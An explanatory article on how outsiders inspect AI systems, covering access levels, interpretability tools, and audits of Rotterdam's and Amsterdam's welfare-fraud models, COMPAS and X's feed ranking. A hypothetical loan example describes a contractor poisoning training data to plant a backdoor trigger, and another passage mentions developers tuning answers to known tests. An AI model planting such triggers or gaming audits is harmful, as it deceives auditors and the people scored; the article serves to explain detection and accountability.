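# External inspection of AI systems' design, incentives and decision pipelines

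## What outsiders can inspect and how it differs from reading a model's internals

External inspection of an AI system is examination by people who neither build nor run it. Banks use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, cities use them to pick welfare claims for fraud checks, social networks use them to order posts, and companies sell chatbots that answer questions on nearly anything. The people affected by such a system have an interest in its design, in what its makers reward it for, and in the steps that lead from an input to a decision. So do the researchers, auditors and officials who examine it on their behalf.

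An outsider can learn a good deal about an AI system's design, incentives and decision pipeline from documents, code, test results and observation, without understanding the computations inside the system, which are the subject of a separate field called mechanistic interpretability. People often use "transparency" for both kinds of understanding. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines it as the ability of outside observers to understand a system's "decision processes and inner workings". Someone can have either kind of understanding without the other. For example, they may know every step by which a bank arrives at its refusals but not know what happens inside the bank's model.

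### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. Most current AI uses neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple arithmetic and a very large set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. The system is the model together with its data sources, instructions, filters, thresholds, tools and human steps. For example, a chatbot company writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), connects a search tool and filters the answers. The company can change any of these overnight, which changes the chatbot's behaviour without changing the weights.

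*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that deployed systems rarely consist of a single model, and that some failures start in data collection or in the connections between components. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig) adds that harm can also come from how a system is used. Even if a model scores people correctly, the system may still do damage because no human can overrule the score or because nobody taught the human reviewer how to read it.

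Hauer and colleagues divide "the source code" into the code that trains a model and the finished model, which sits inside further code that feeds it new cases. The training settings and quality measures are usually in neither part, and with some methods, just reordering the training data produces a different model. Someone who has the code may therefore still be unable to say what the system will do. Often they don't need the code and can learn more by making up test cases and running them.

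An outsider can ask about three things. The design is what the system is for, how its makers built it to do that, and, in the phrase of Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, why they built it that way "instead of some other way". The decision pipeline is the ordered steps by which the system turns an input into an action or decision. The incentives need more care, because the word covers several layers:

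- The training reward, or objective, is the quantity that training pushes the model to maximise. For a lender's model it might be accuracy in predicting missed payments.
- The product metric is the number that staff watch and tune the whole system towards, such as the share of applications decided within a minute. Kroll gives the case of online advertising, where companies pay for the upkeep of systems that raise click-through rates even when it is hard to tell why a given person saw a given advertisement.
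- The commercial interest is whatever earns the organisation money or keeps it ahead of rivals. For the lender that is interest and fees. Among the most advanced AI companies, Vadlamani and colleagues argue, competition favours quick releases and high benchmark scores over slow study of risks.

Evidence about one layer is poor evidence about the others. The objective is found in training code and data, the product metric in internal dashboards and memos, and the commercial interest in accounts and contracts.

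A goal can also differ from the objective that stands in for it. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) gives the example of an airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing. The airline could count a customer as lost after a year without revenue, or only after a year without revenue and without flights. A customer whose only flight that year was on a free promotional ticket is lost under the first definition but not the second. Models built on the two definitions will therefore give different answers, even though the business goal is the same.

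### Four kinds of access

How much an outsider can learn about an AI system depends mostly on the access the organisation grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds, and later writers have largely kept its terms.

| Access | What the outsider gets | Questions an outsider can answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and observe outputs | What does the system do with this input? Do two applicants who differ only in postcode get different answers? |
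| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | How close was the call? Did the model nearly give another answer? |
| White-box | The weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input) and the ability to train the model further | What information does the model carry, and which internal steps produce the output? Does a little more training bring back an ability the developer tried to remove? |
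| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details, internal test results, help from staff | What did the developer train the model to maximise? Which faults did the developer's own tests find, and what did it do about them? |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that white-box access includes grey-box access, which in turn includes black-box access, while outside-the-box access is separate from all three. A person who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access but may know nothing about its training data. A regulator may have extensive documentation about a model without ever having sent it an input.

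Of the four terms, "grey-box" has the least settled meaning. For Casper and colleagues, it means partial access to the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses it to mean full access to everything around the model (logs, system prompts and records of an AI agent's tool calls) but no access to the weights. When an auditor reports having had grey-box access, readers therefore need to check which meaning is intended.

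Black-box testing can find serious faults. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will reoffend, by comparing its scores with what people later did. As Kroll recounts, COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, because a given score meant the same thing for each group. Both sides used the same data but had no agreed standard of fairness, and more access would not have given them one.

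But black-box testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so their findings depend on what they thought to try. Casper and colleagues add that these testers can't study an output filter separately from the model behind it, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because its results come from the actual system that people will encounter. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position that black-box access alone is not enough.

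External testing and reading a model's internals differ most when an auditor wants to show that a system lacks some property. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. Even a thousand even-handed answers would not prove that the next one will be even-handed. If statistical tests on the model's activations could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor would have stronger grounds for ruling the behaviour out, although a weak test can miss information that is there.

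Outside-the-box access instead helps auditors trace a fault back to a choice the developer made. An auditor who learns that the developer drew its human raters from one narrow group knows which biases to test for, and an auditor who has read the internal test results needn't repeat those tests. How much of each kind of access an audit needs depends on its question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that data and computing power mattered more for measuring fairness, and access to the model more for catching lies and doctored answers. In practice, outsiders seldom get to choose. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes anything deeper than black-box access to the leading companies' systems as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

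### Who inspects, and what they can check

Outsiders differ widely in what they need to know and what they can see. Members of the public mostly need to know that a system exists, what it is for and what information it takes into account; Kroll treats the system's existence and scope as the part that nearly everyone must learn. They and most outside researchers have black-box access at best. Business customers who build on another company's model see more, because they have the prompts, logs and tool records of their own deployment. Researchers vetted by a company or public body may get data that is withheld from everyone else. Vadlamani and colleagues place independent auditors at the grey-box level and regulators at grey or white. They list only the organisation's own teams as routinely having white-box access.

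Several proposals would give outsiders deeper access when the stakes are higher. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a small update to an existing model. It pairs grey-box access with substantial information for a release with a large jump in ability. Its top level combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

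Receiving information is also different from checking it. Hauer and colleagues use "transparency mechanism" for any disclosure about a system's development or use, and "inspectability mechanism" only for an arrangement that lets a third party explore and query the system. Publishing an accuracy figure is a transparency mechanism, while a connection through which outsiders can run their own test cases, with known correct answers, is an inspectability mechanism because it lets them find out whether the figure is true. External inspectability here means how far people outside the organisation can examine and check a system's design, objectives and decision pipeline.

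Auditability is a closely related concept. In an audit, an independent party checks claims against evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo such an assessment against set standards. It depends on things like version records, data trails and access to logs. According to the paper, a system can be auditable even if nobody can explain its individual outputs.

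### What mechanistic interpretability studies

Developers design a neural network's training but not the resulting mechanism, which they rarely understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to understand that mechanism well enough to predict or control what the network does.

Researchers search a model's activations for features, meaning patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or an angry tone. Single neurons seldom match single features, apparently because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a mix of a few entries from a very long list, and researchers hope each entry is one feature. The rewriting loses a lot of information. When its activations were rewritten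 using a list of 16 million entries, OpenAI's GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a chosen concept is present. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers. A probe's reading shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

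To test whether an activation affects a model's output, researchers change the activation and watch the output. For example, they give the model "the capital of France is", swap in activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Steering means pushing activations towards a feature to alter the model's behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes steering with features from sparse autoencoders as still too unreliable for debugging.

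### One loan system, three faults

A hypothetical lender shows which parts of a decision process each kind of access covers. An outside credit bureau sends the lender each applicant's income, debts and repayment history, which a neural network turns into a score from 0 to 100. The software approves everyone who scores 60 or more and refuses the rest, and a human reviewer confirms or overturns each refusal.

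The lender tells applicants that the score estimates whether they will repay a five-year loan. The design file shows that the developers trained the model to predict a missed payment in the first six months, because the lender's usable records went back no further. A borrower who pays for two years and then defaults therefore counts as safe. No quantity of test applications would reveal this, because they return scores with no indication of what the scores measure. The weights wouldn't reveal it either, because they only produce an unlabeled number. For now, the fault is visible only in the design documents, though repayment records would eventually expose it, some years after the lender had paid out the money.

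Last month the bureau began sending self-employed people's income as a monthly figure instead of a yearly one. A plumber who earns £36,000 a year now appears to the model as earning £3,000 a year. The lender's documents all still describe a yearly figure, which was correct as far as their authors knew. The model responds correctly to the figure it receives and refuses the application, and the reviewer sees the same wrong number and confirms the refusal. An outsider will find the gap in an afternoon by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant is employed or self-employed. The lender's logs, which are only stored inputs and outputs, would show it too.

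The third fault is deliberate. A contractor who helped train the model added false records so that any 52-year-old who asks for exactly £7,431 over 37 months gets a top score, then deleted the records. The documents and remaining data look clean, so the only trace of the contractor's work is in the weights. Suppose the lender offers loans from £1,000 to £25,000 in whole pounds, over 12 to 60 months, to people aged 18 to 80. That makes about 74 million combinations (24,001 × 49 × 63), and a tester who submits 10,000 random applications has roughly one chance in 7,400 of hitting the right one. An analyst with the weights can search for a feature that stays inactive on ordinary applications, activate it, and see whether the score jumps, but this is far from certain to work. Casper and colleagues say black-box tests miss hidden triggers like this one, known as backdoors, but they also call the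 available interpretability methods imperfect.

### Whether any system is inscrutable

Only the contractor's trick required a look inside the model, and Kroll thinks that critics and engineers alike overstate how much the inside matters. In his view, no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody decided that it was fit for a purpose, had reasons for thinking so, and can be asked for them. He considers it a category error to call the system a mystery, because doing so shifts attention from the people who chose the tool to the tool itself. He imagines a credit model that has learned that well-dressed borrowers repay. The correlation may be strong, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a competent review would reject the model on that ground without tracing its computations. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to point a learning program at some data with no account of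 what the result should capture.

He grants that the people who need design information for a review generally can't get it, and he blames power for that, where others blame complexity. His argument establishes that the reasons behind a design exist and that outsiders could examine them, but it doesn't give anyone access to the records.

Loi and colleagues turn the idea into "design publicity", a list of what the organisation should publish: the system's goal, how its makers translated that goal into something measurable, how well the system performs by that measure, and whether the operator applies the same rule to everyone. Their example is face recognition at a stadium gate. The vendor would have to declare, for instance, that it counts letting in one terrorist as no worse than turning away one innocent fan. Security experts could then object, which they can't do while the weighting is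 hidden in the software.

*Transparency as design publicity* is sceptical of the usual alternative, which is to explain each decision. An explanation such as "You would have got the loan with a higher income" assumes that income ought to count. It can also hide discrimination, since a postcode may stand in for race in a model that has no field for race. More contentiously, the paper argues that a justified rule, consistently applied, justifies even its mistakes, including the refusal of a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Ganapini (2021), in a summary of the same title, likes the approach but would keep explanations of individual decisions to check what went wrong.

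The opposing view starts from how developers make these models. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that ordinary software does what a person programmed it to do, whereas nobody knows precisely why a generative model makes its choices. Sharkey and colleagues say that AI capabilities "are not designed by humans". If that is right, much of what Kroll proposes to examine doesn't exist. The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that safety requires understanding how the trained system works as a whole, which piecemeal explanations don't provide. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article, makes a civic version of the objection, arguing that people can't meaningfully contest a decision, and officials can't catch a failing model, without some explanation of the model's logic.

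The value of external inspection depends largely on how far a statement of purpose determines a system's behaviour. The hypothetical lender has one goal for its model and can compare the scores with who repaid, so Kroll's programme of stating the goal, justifying the measure and testing it against real outcomes suits it well. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list of intended behaviours, and its developers discover some of its abilities only after training. Its design documents record what the developers were aiming for but don't show why it gave a particular answer, which interpretability researchers can't yet explain reliably either.

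Behavioural and mechanistic methods inform each other more than the dispute over them suggests. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the split between them misleading at best, because researchers learn from a model's behaviour which mechanisms to look for. Neither method can answer every question. Even a complete map of the lender's network would not show whether its six-month target can fairly stand in for five years, because that is a question about lending.

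## Welfare scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Like the hypothetical lender's network, the model had a single task and a measurable result. Reporters eventually obtained almost everything that went into it.

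### How reporters obtained the model

Reporters at Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, spent two years asking governments that score their citizens for the training code, the finished model file and the training data. They filed more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code.

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city's first reply contained the training code, the variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations and the handbook for its data scientists. Getting the model file took months of further negotiation. The city released it when faced with possible court action, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the Pulitzer Center's copy of the story that Lighthouse published with WIRED magazine.

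Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable. In the page's source code, the reporters found the rows of data behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked them to delete the data, but they kept it until they had published. The most detailed part of the inspection therefore depended on a clerical mistake, and Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam. The data didn't include the labels, which recorded whether investigators had found fraud in each case.

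### From a caseworker's note to a home visit

The reporters invented a recipient called Sara to show how the pipeline worked. She is a single mother of two who has recently left a long relationship and runs out of money before the end of each month. Her caseworker has noted that her clothing, makeup or hairstyle is unsuitable for a job application.

The model uses 315 variables about Sara, including her age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of her last relationship and the number of times she has emailed the city. Of these, 54 come from caseworkers' subjective judgements. The software turns a written comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so a note that Sara "shows desire to achieve results" counts the same as a note that she shows none. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes fed a fraud model.

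Her data then pass through 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, up to nine in Rotterdam's case, in which each answer determines the next question and the last one leads to a number. The training method, gradient boosting, builds the trees one after another, each meant to correct the errors of those before it. The software adds up Sara's 500 numbers and rescales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. Because the questions depend on earlier answers, a tree may use information about children for a woman and about proficiency in Dutch for a man, so the file contains no single number for the effect of being a woman on the score.

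The city ranked all recipients by risk score. The top tenth could be investigated, and the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits from investigators who reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands. The Pulitzer Center reports that government-backed auditors found in 2021 that recipients couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

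To show what moved Sara up the list, the reporters started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He ranked 16,815 on a scale where 30,000 is the highest risk and people from about 27,000 up risk investigation. Changing the profile to a woman raised it 4,542 places, adding two children raised it another 2,134, and adding the end of a long relationship raised it 3,267 more. Adding money trouble raised it the last 1,959 places to about 28,700, above the investigation threshold. These ranks are estimates, because the reporters knew only the average and spread of the city's real scores and had to simulate the full list. The effect of each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made, because the model's decision trees combine attributes.

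### Changing one attribute at a time

Women on welfare may differ from men in age, language or housing, so comparing their scores shows who gets flagged but doesn't isolate the effect of gender. Braun and colleagues therefore made two copies of the training data, set everyone's gender to female in one and male in the other, left everything else unchanged and recomputed all the scores. Any difference between the copies had to come from the gender field. They repeated this for the other variables, changing linked ones together. For example, someone recorded as having two children must also be recorded as a parent. They found more than 130 such links in the city's code and data.

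Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. Language had a larger effect. About 20 variables concerned it, and when the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they set it to good. The model had no field for ethnicity, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. The city later concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

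Real parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but making everyone in the data a parent of one child raised the figure to only 1.09. Much of the effect therefore came from traits that often go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Age had the strongest single influence and could on its own move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the young scoring highest.

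This is a black-box test, because nobody had to interpret the 500 trees. Still, having the file let the reporters run as many cases as they liked, and they learned from the code what the variables meant. The test's weakness is that it creates combinations of traits that may not occur in real people, such as a parent over 60 with a toddler. Braun and colleagues reran it on artificial data built to resemble the real records and mostly got similar results.

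The model was also a poor predictor. According to the city's own evaluation, it was 50 percent better than random selection at finding fraud. Random checks had found a breach in about 21 percent of recipients, so if the evaluation compared the share of checks that found a breach, the figure for people the model selected would have been about 32 percent. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is harsher than the city's figure suggests, but by either assessment most of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong.

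### Faults outside the model

Rotterdam trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. It had picked some at random, some after anonymous tips and some in themed checks, for example of all men in one postcode. If neighbours mostly report women, and tips uncover more breaches than random checks do, the model will score women as riskier even if men break the rules just as often. The city declined to explain how it had selected these people, so the reporters couldn't measure this effect. They did find that about half of the training cases involved a breach, compared with 21 percent in the random sample.

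They could also count the recipients under 27 in the training data. There were 52, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Even a complete explanation of the model's decision trees would have shown only that being young raised the score, not how little evidence there was for it.

The label was also faulty, because "fraud" covered everything from organised crime to a form filled in wrongly. The city says that many breaches occur because recipients often don't understand their duty to report small changes in income or household immediately. The city wanted to find people who cheat, but training led the model to select people who resembled anyone with a recorded breach. People who struggle with Dutch forms will be over-represented among those with recorded breaches. In addition, half the people in the data had the language code 0, and the city didn't know what it meant.

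Rotterdam's code contained a test for whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city never ran it. It did run similar tests, found over-selection, and changed the variables four times before it suspended the system in 2021. In a book chapter, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) discuss ideas about the ideal welfare recipient that are older than the algorithm.

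Without the labels, the reporters could show that being a woman raised a person's score but not whether women broke the rules more often. Rotterdam refused to release the figures needed to find out, citing legal grounds it didn't specify.

### COMPAS, with outcomes but no model

The journalists who examined COMPAS, the American reoffending score, in 2016 had the opposite problem, because they obtained scores and outcomes but never got the model. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, released the scores of 18,610 people under the state's open-records law. The reporters matched names and birth dates with court records to see whom the police arrested again within two years, which gave them both scores and outcomes for 7,214 people. The vendor, Northpointe, described the basics of its formula but, according to ProPublica's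 *Machine Bias*, kept the calculations secret as proprietary.

COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 23 percent of the white ones. Northpointe's defence, that a score meant the same for each group, roughly holds too, since 63 percent of the black defendants with those scores and 59 percent of the white ones did reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both sides could be right. For any group and any cut-off,

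FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

In the Broward data the base rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. Suppose a hypothetical tool scores 1,000 people from each group, with 60 percent precision and a 40 percent miss rate among reoffenders in both. In the first group 510 people reoffend and the tool flags 306 of them. At 60 percent precision it flags 510 people in all, so 204 of the 490 non-reoffenders, or 42 percent, are wrongly flagged. In the second group it flags 234 of the 390 reoffenders and 390 people in all, so 156 of the 610 non-reoffenders, or 26 percent, are wrongly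 flagged. Precision and miss rate are the same for both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the base rates. Closing it would mean accepting unequal precision or unequal miss rates.

That arithmetic doesn't show whether COMPAS treats otherwise similar people differently by race. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites a regression in which black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for age, gender, criminal history and later reoffending. It also says that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with higher scores, but ProPublica's own tables contradict this.

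*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) disputed the regression. The researchers plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. Northpointe's documentation implied a straight line, but they found a bent one. Once they subtracted this age effect, the scores no longer necessarily depended on race. But they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they concede that only the designers could verify their hypotheses. Outsiders weren't sure how many inputs the model had. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant (Northpointe's new name) complained that other researchers had wrongly counted 137 inputs, most of which play no part in the risk score.

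An analyst with the model file could have settled the argument about age by changing each defendant's age and recomputing the score, as the reporters later did in Rotterdam. This would not have settled the argument about fairness.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own fraud model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits, in which officials using a risk-profiling algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Smart Check was meant to screen new welfare applications and pick out those worth investigating. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it did, and save €2.4 million a year.

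Amsterdam's welfare-scoring project followed most of the advice available at the time. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, carried by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that people can see how each one affects a score. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. It sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

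When Lighthouse asked for the code and documents in January 2023, Amsterdam provided them immediately. It also let the reporters test the model against real outcomes, which Rotterdam never did. Data protection law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records, so the reporters designed the tests, and the city ran them and gave the reporters totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required some trust. The reporters saw no sign of altered numbers, and the totals largely matched internal reports, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

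The first version of the model produced these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

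The model disadvantaged foreigners by the first three measures and the Dutch by the last. Chouldechova's identity again explains the conflict, since the two groups had different rates of faulty applications. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it saw needless investigation as the harm and thought each group should bear the same share of it.

Amsterdam reweighted the training data to reduce the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. It gave more weight to Western applicants with real errors and non-Western applicants without them, and less weight to Western applicants without errors and non-Western applicants with them. In tests on past applications, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city hadn't compared those two groups.

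The pilot ran from June to August 2023 on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than foreigners. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off for flagging was too low, which is unsurprising, since more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. The cut-off would have been easy to raise. The reversal in bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it in a sample of that size.

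The team wanted another year to refine the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam's openness let critics see the plan early but gave them no power to stop it. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, saw the plan in 2021 and got the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued. It listed Smart Check in a public algorithm register, a step the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, but did not tell the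 elected city council about the system until the month of the planned launch. The city ended the project because of its own measurement of the pilot, a year and a half before the reporters published theirs.

Having a readable model didn't prevent the failure either. Charts of the 15 inputs show how Smart Check scores an application, but nobody could predict from them how many wrongful flags each group would get, because that also depends on who applies and who makes mistakes.

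Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose selections were biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the process and has postponed it several times.

### Welfare scoring in Europe since 2025

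France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores claimants to choose whom to check. It had told Lighthouse that it had never audited its model for bias, but by November 2025 its ethics committee was discussing discriminatory bias in the agency's new model and why some groups are over-represented among high scores (CNAF, 2025). The minutes also record that the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to give up such targeting and choose people at random, or at least to justify any other method very rigorously.

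On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the new model's source code, having earlier refused to disclose the code of a model in use. It called the new algorithm "more transparent" and listed the criteria it uses. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net welcomed the release but considers it insufficient. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) cites an internal study from 2025 that the group obtained independently and that, it says, acknowledges discriminatory effects. In a court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) adds that the study covers both the old model and its replacement. As in Rotterdam, the published code is the less useful part of the evidence, because it doesn't show how scores are distributed across real claimants. EDRi's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that 25 organisations were challenging the system before the Conseil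 d'État, France's highest administrative court, by January 2026.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which reviews cases in nine countries including Denmark, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. It would rely on transparency and other safeguards only in other areas. It argues that technical fixes can't remove bias that comes from how officials collect data and whom they choose to suspect. Rotterdam's training cases and Amsterdam's pilot both support that argument. Unless cities also moved to random checks, a ban on profiling would still leave caseworkers to choose whom to investigate. Amsterdam is unusual in having measured how its caseworkers make that choice.

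## X's published feed-ranking code

The social network X began publishing parts of its feed-ranking code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, though it had no legal duty to do so. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone would be able to work out, "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined a later release and found that it omitted the components that decide most outcomes. But X has also published its formula for how much a likely reply counts compared with a likely like, and companies normally keep such formulas private.

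### How the 2023 pipeline ranked a post

People post on the platform about 500 million times a day. According to Twitter's description, its software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts whenever someone opened the "For You" feed. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from strangers. The software found strangers' posts by checking what people in the user's network had engaged with and by matching users to posts through about 145,000 communities of shared interest.

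A neural network with about 48 million weights then estimated how likely this user was to take each of ten actions on each candidate, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

These fixed numbers are called weights too, but they are settings that staff can change at any time, unlike the weights a network learns in training. They are called action weights here to keep the two apart. A guide by two engineers, Brigadir and Boykis, in *awesome twitter algo*, lists the first published set:

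| Predicted action | Action weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 27 (soon cut to 13.5) |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| Visit to the author's profile, with a like or reply there | 12 |
| Opening the conversation, then replying, liking or staying two minutes | 11 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Blocking or muting the author, or asking to see less | −74 |
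| Reporting the post | −369 |

After computing the sum, the software adjusted the scores. It multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the user didn't follow by 0.75 and lowered the score of a second post by the same author. It multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for users who followed the subscriber and by 2 for everyone else. It removed posts from blocked and muted accounts, and mixed in the advertisements last.

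Suppose a user could see either a question, "What's the worst advice you ever got?", or a photo of a sunset. The network gives the question a 5 percent chance of a like, 0.5 percent of a repost and 4 percent of a reply. It gives the photo 30 percent, 3 percent and 0.5 percent. With the reply weight at 13.5 and the other actions left aside, the scores are:

- Question: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 1 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.57
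- Photo: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.005 × 13.5 ≈ 0.25

The question ranks first, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. If there is also a one-in-200 chance that the question annoys the user enough to mute its author, the question loses 0.005 × 74 = 0.37. Its score falls to 0.20, and the photo ranks first. A small error in predicting a rare action can therefore reorder a feed.

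### What the release showed about incentives

The network learned to predict engagement, and the action weights determined which kinds of engagement the ranking favored. Brigadir and Boykis point out that the formula rewarded friendly and hostile conversation alike, unless users then muted, blocked or reported someone. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) explains that engaging posts serve the company's commercial interest by keeping people on the site, where they see more advertisements.

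Twitter said publicly that its product metric was "unregretted user minutes", but outsiders didn't know how it measured them. The code contained counters for how often the feed showed posts by Musk, prominent Democrats and prominent Republicans. Messing found that these counters supplied data to the platform on which staff tested product changes. They could have influenced which changes staff adopted, but they didn't directly affect ranking, contrary to what some readers of the code thought. Twitter deleted the counters from the public code soon after people noticed them.

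### What Twitter left out

Twitter withheld the trained network and its training data. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers this unavoidable because releasing either would have violated users' privacy. The company also withheld the advertising code, most of the moderation code and nearly all the configuration files. It published the action weights in a separate document because staff adjust them too often to store them in the code.

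Narayanan argues that data matters much more than code in such a system. Models trained on the same data by different methods will usually behave more alike than models trained by the same method on different data. Even an explicit rule, such as the subscriber boost, can reveal little about its effect. Quadrupling a post's score doesn't quadruple its audience, because the audience also depends on the competing posts and on how early readers react. Only the company could have measured how much the boost changed a post's audience.

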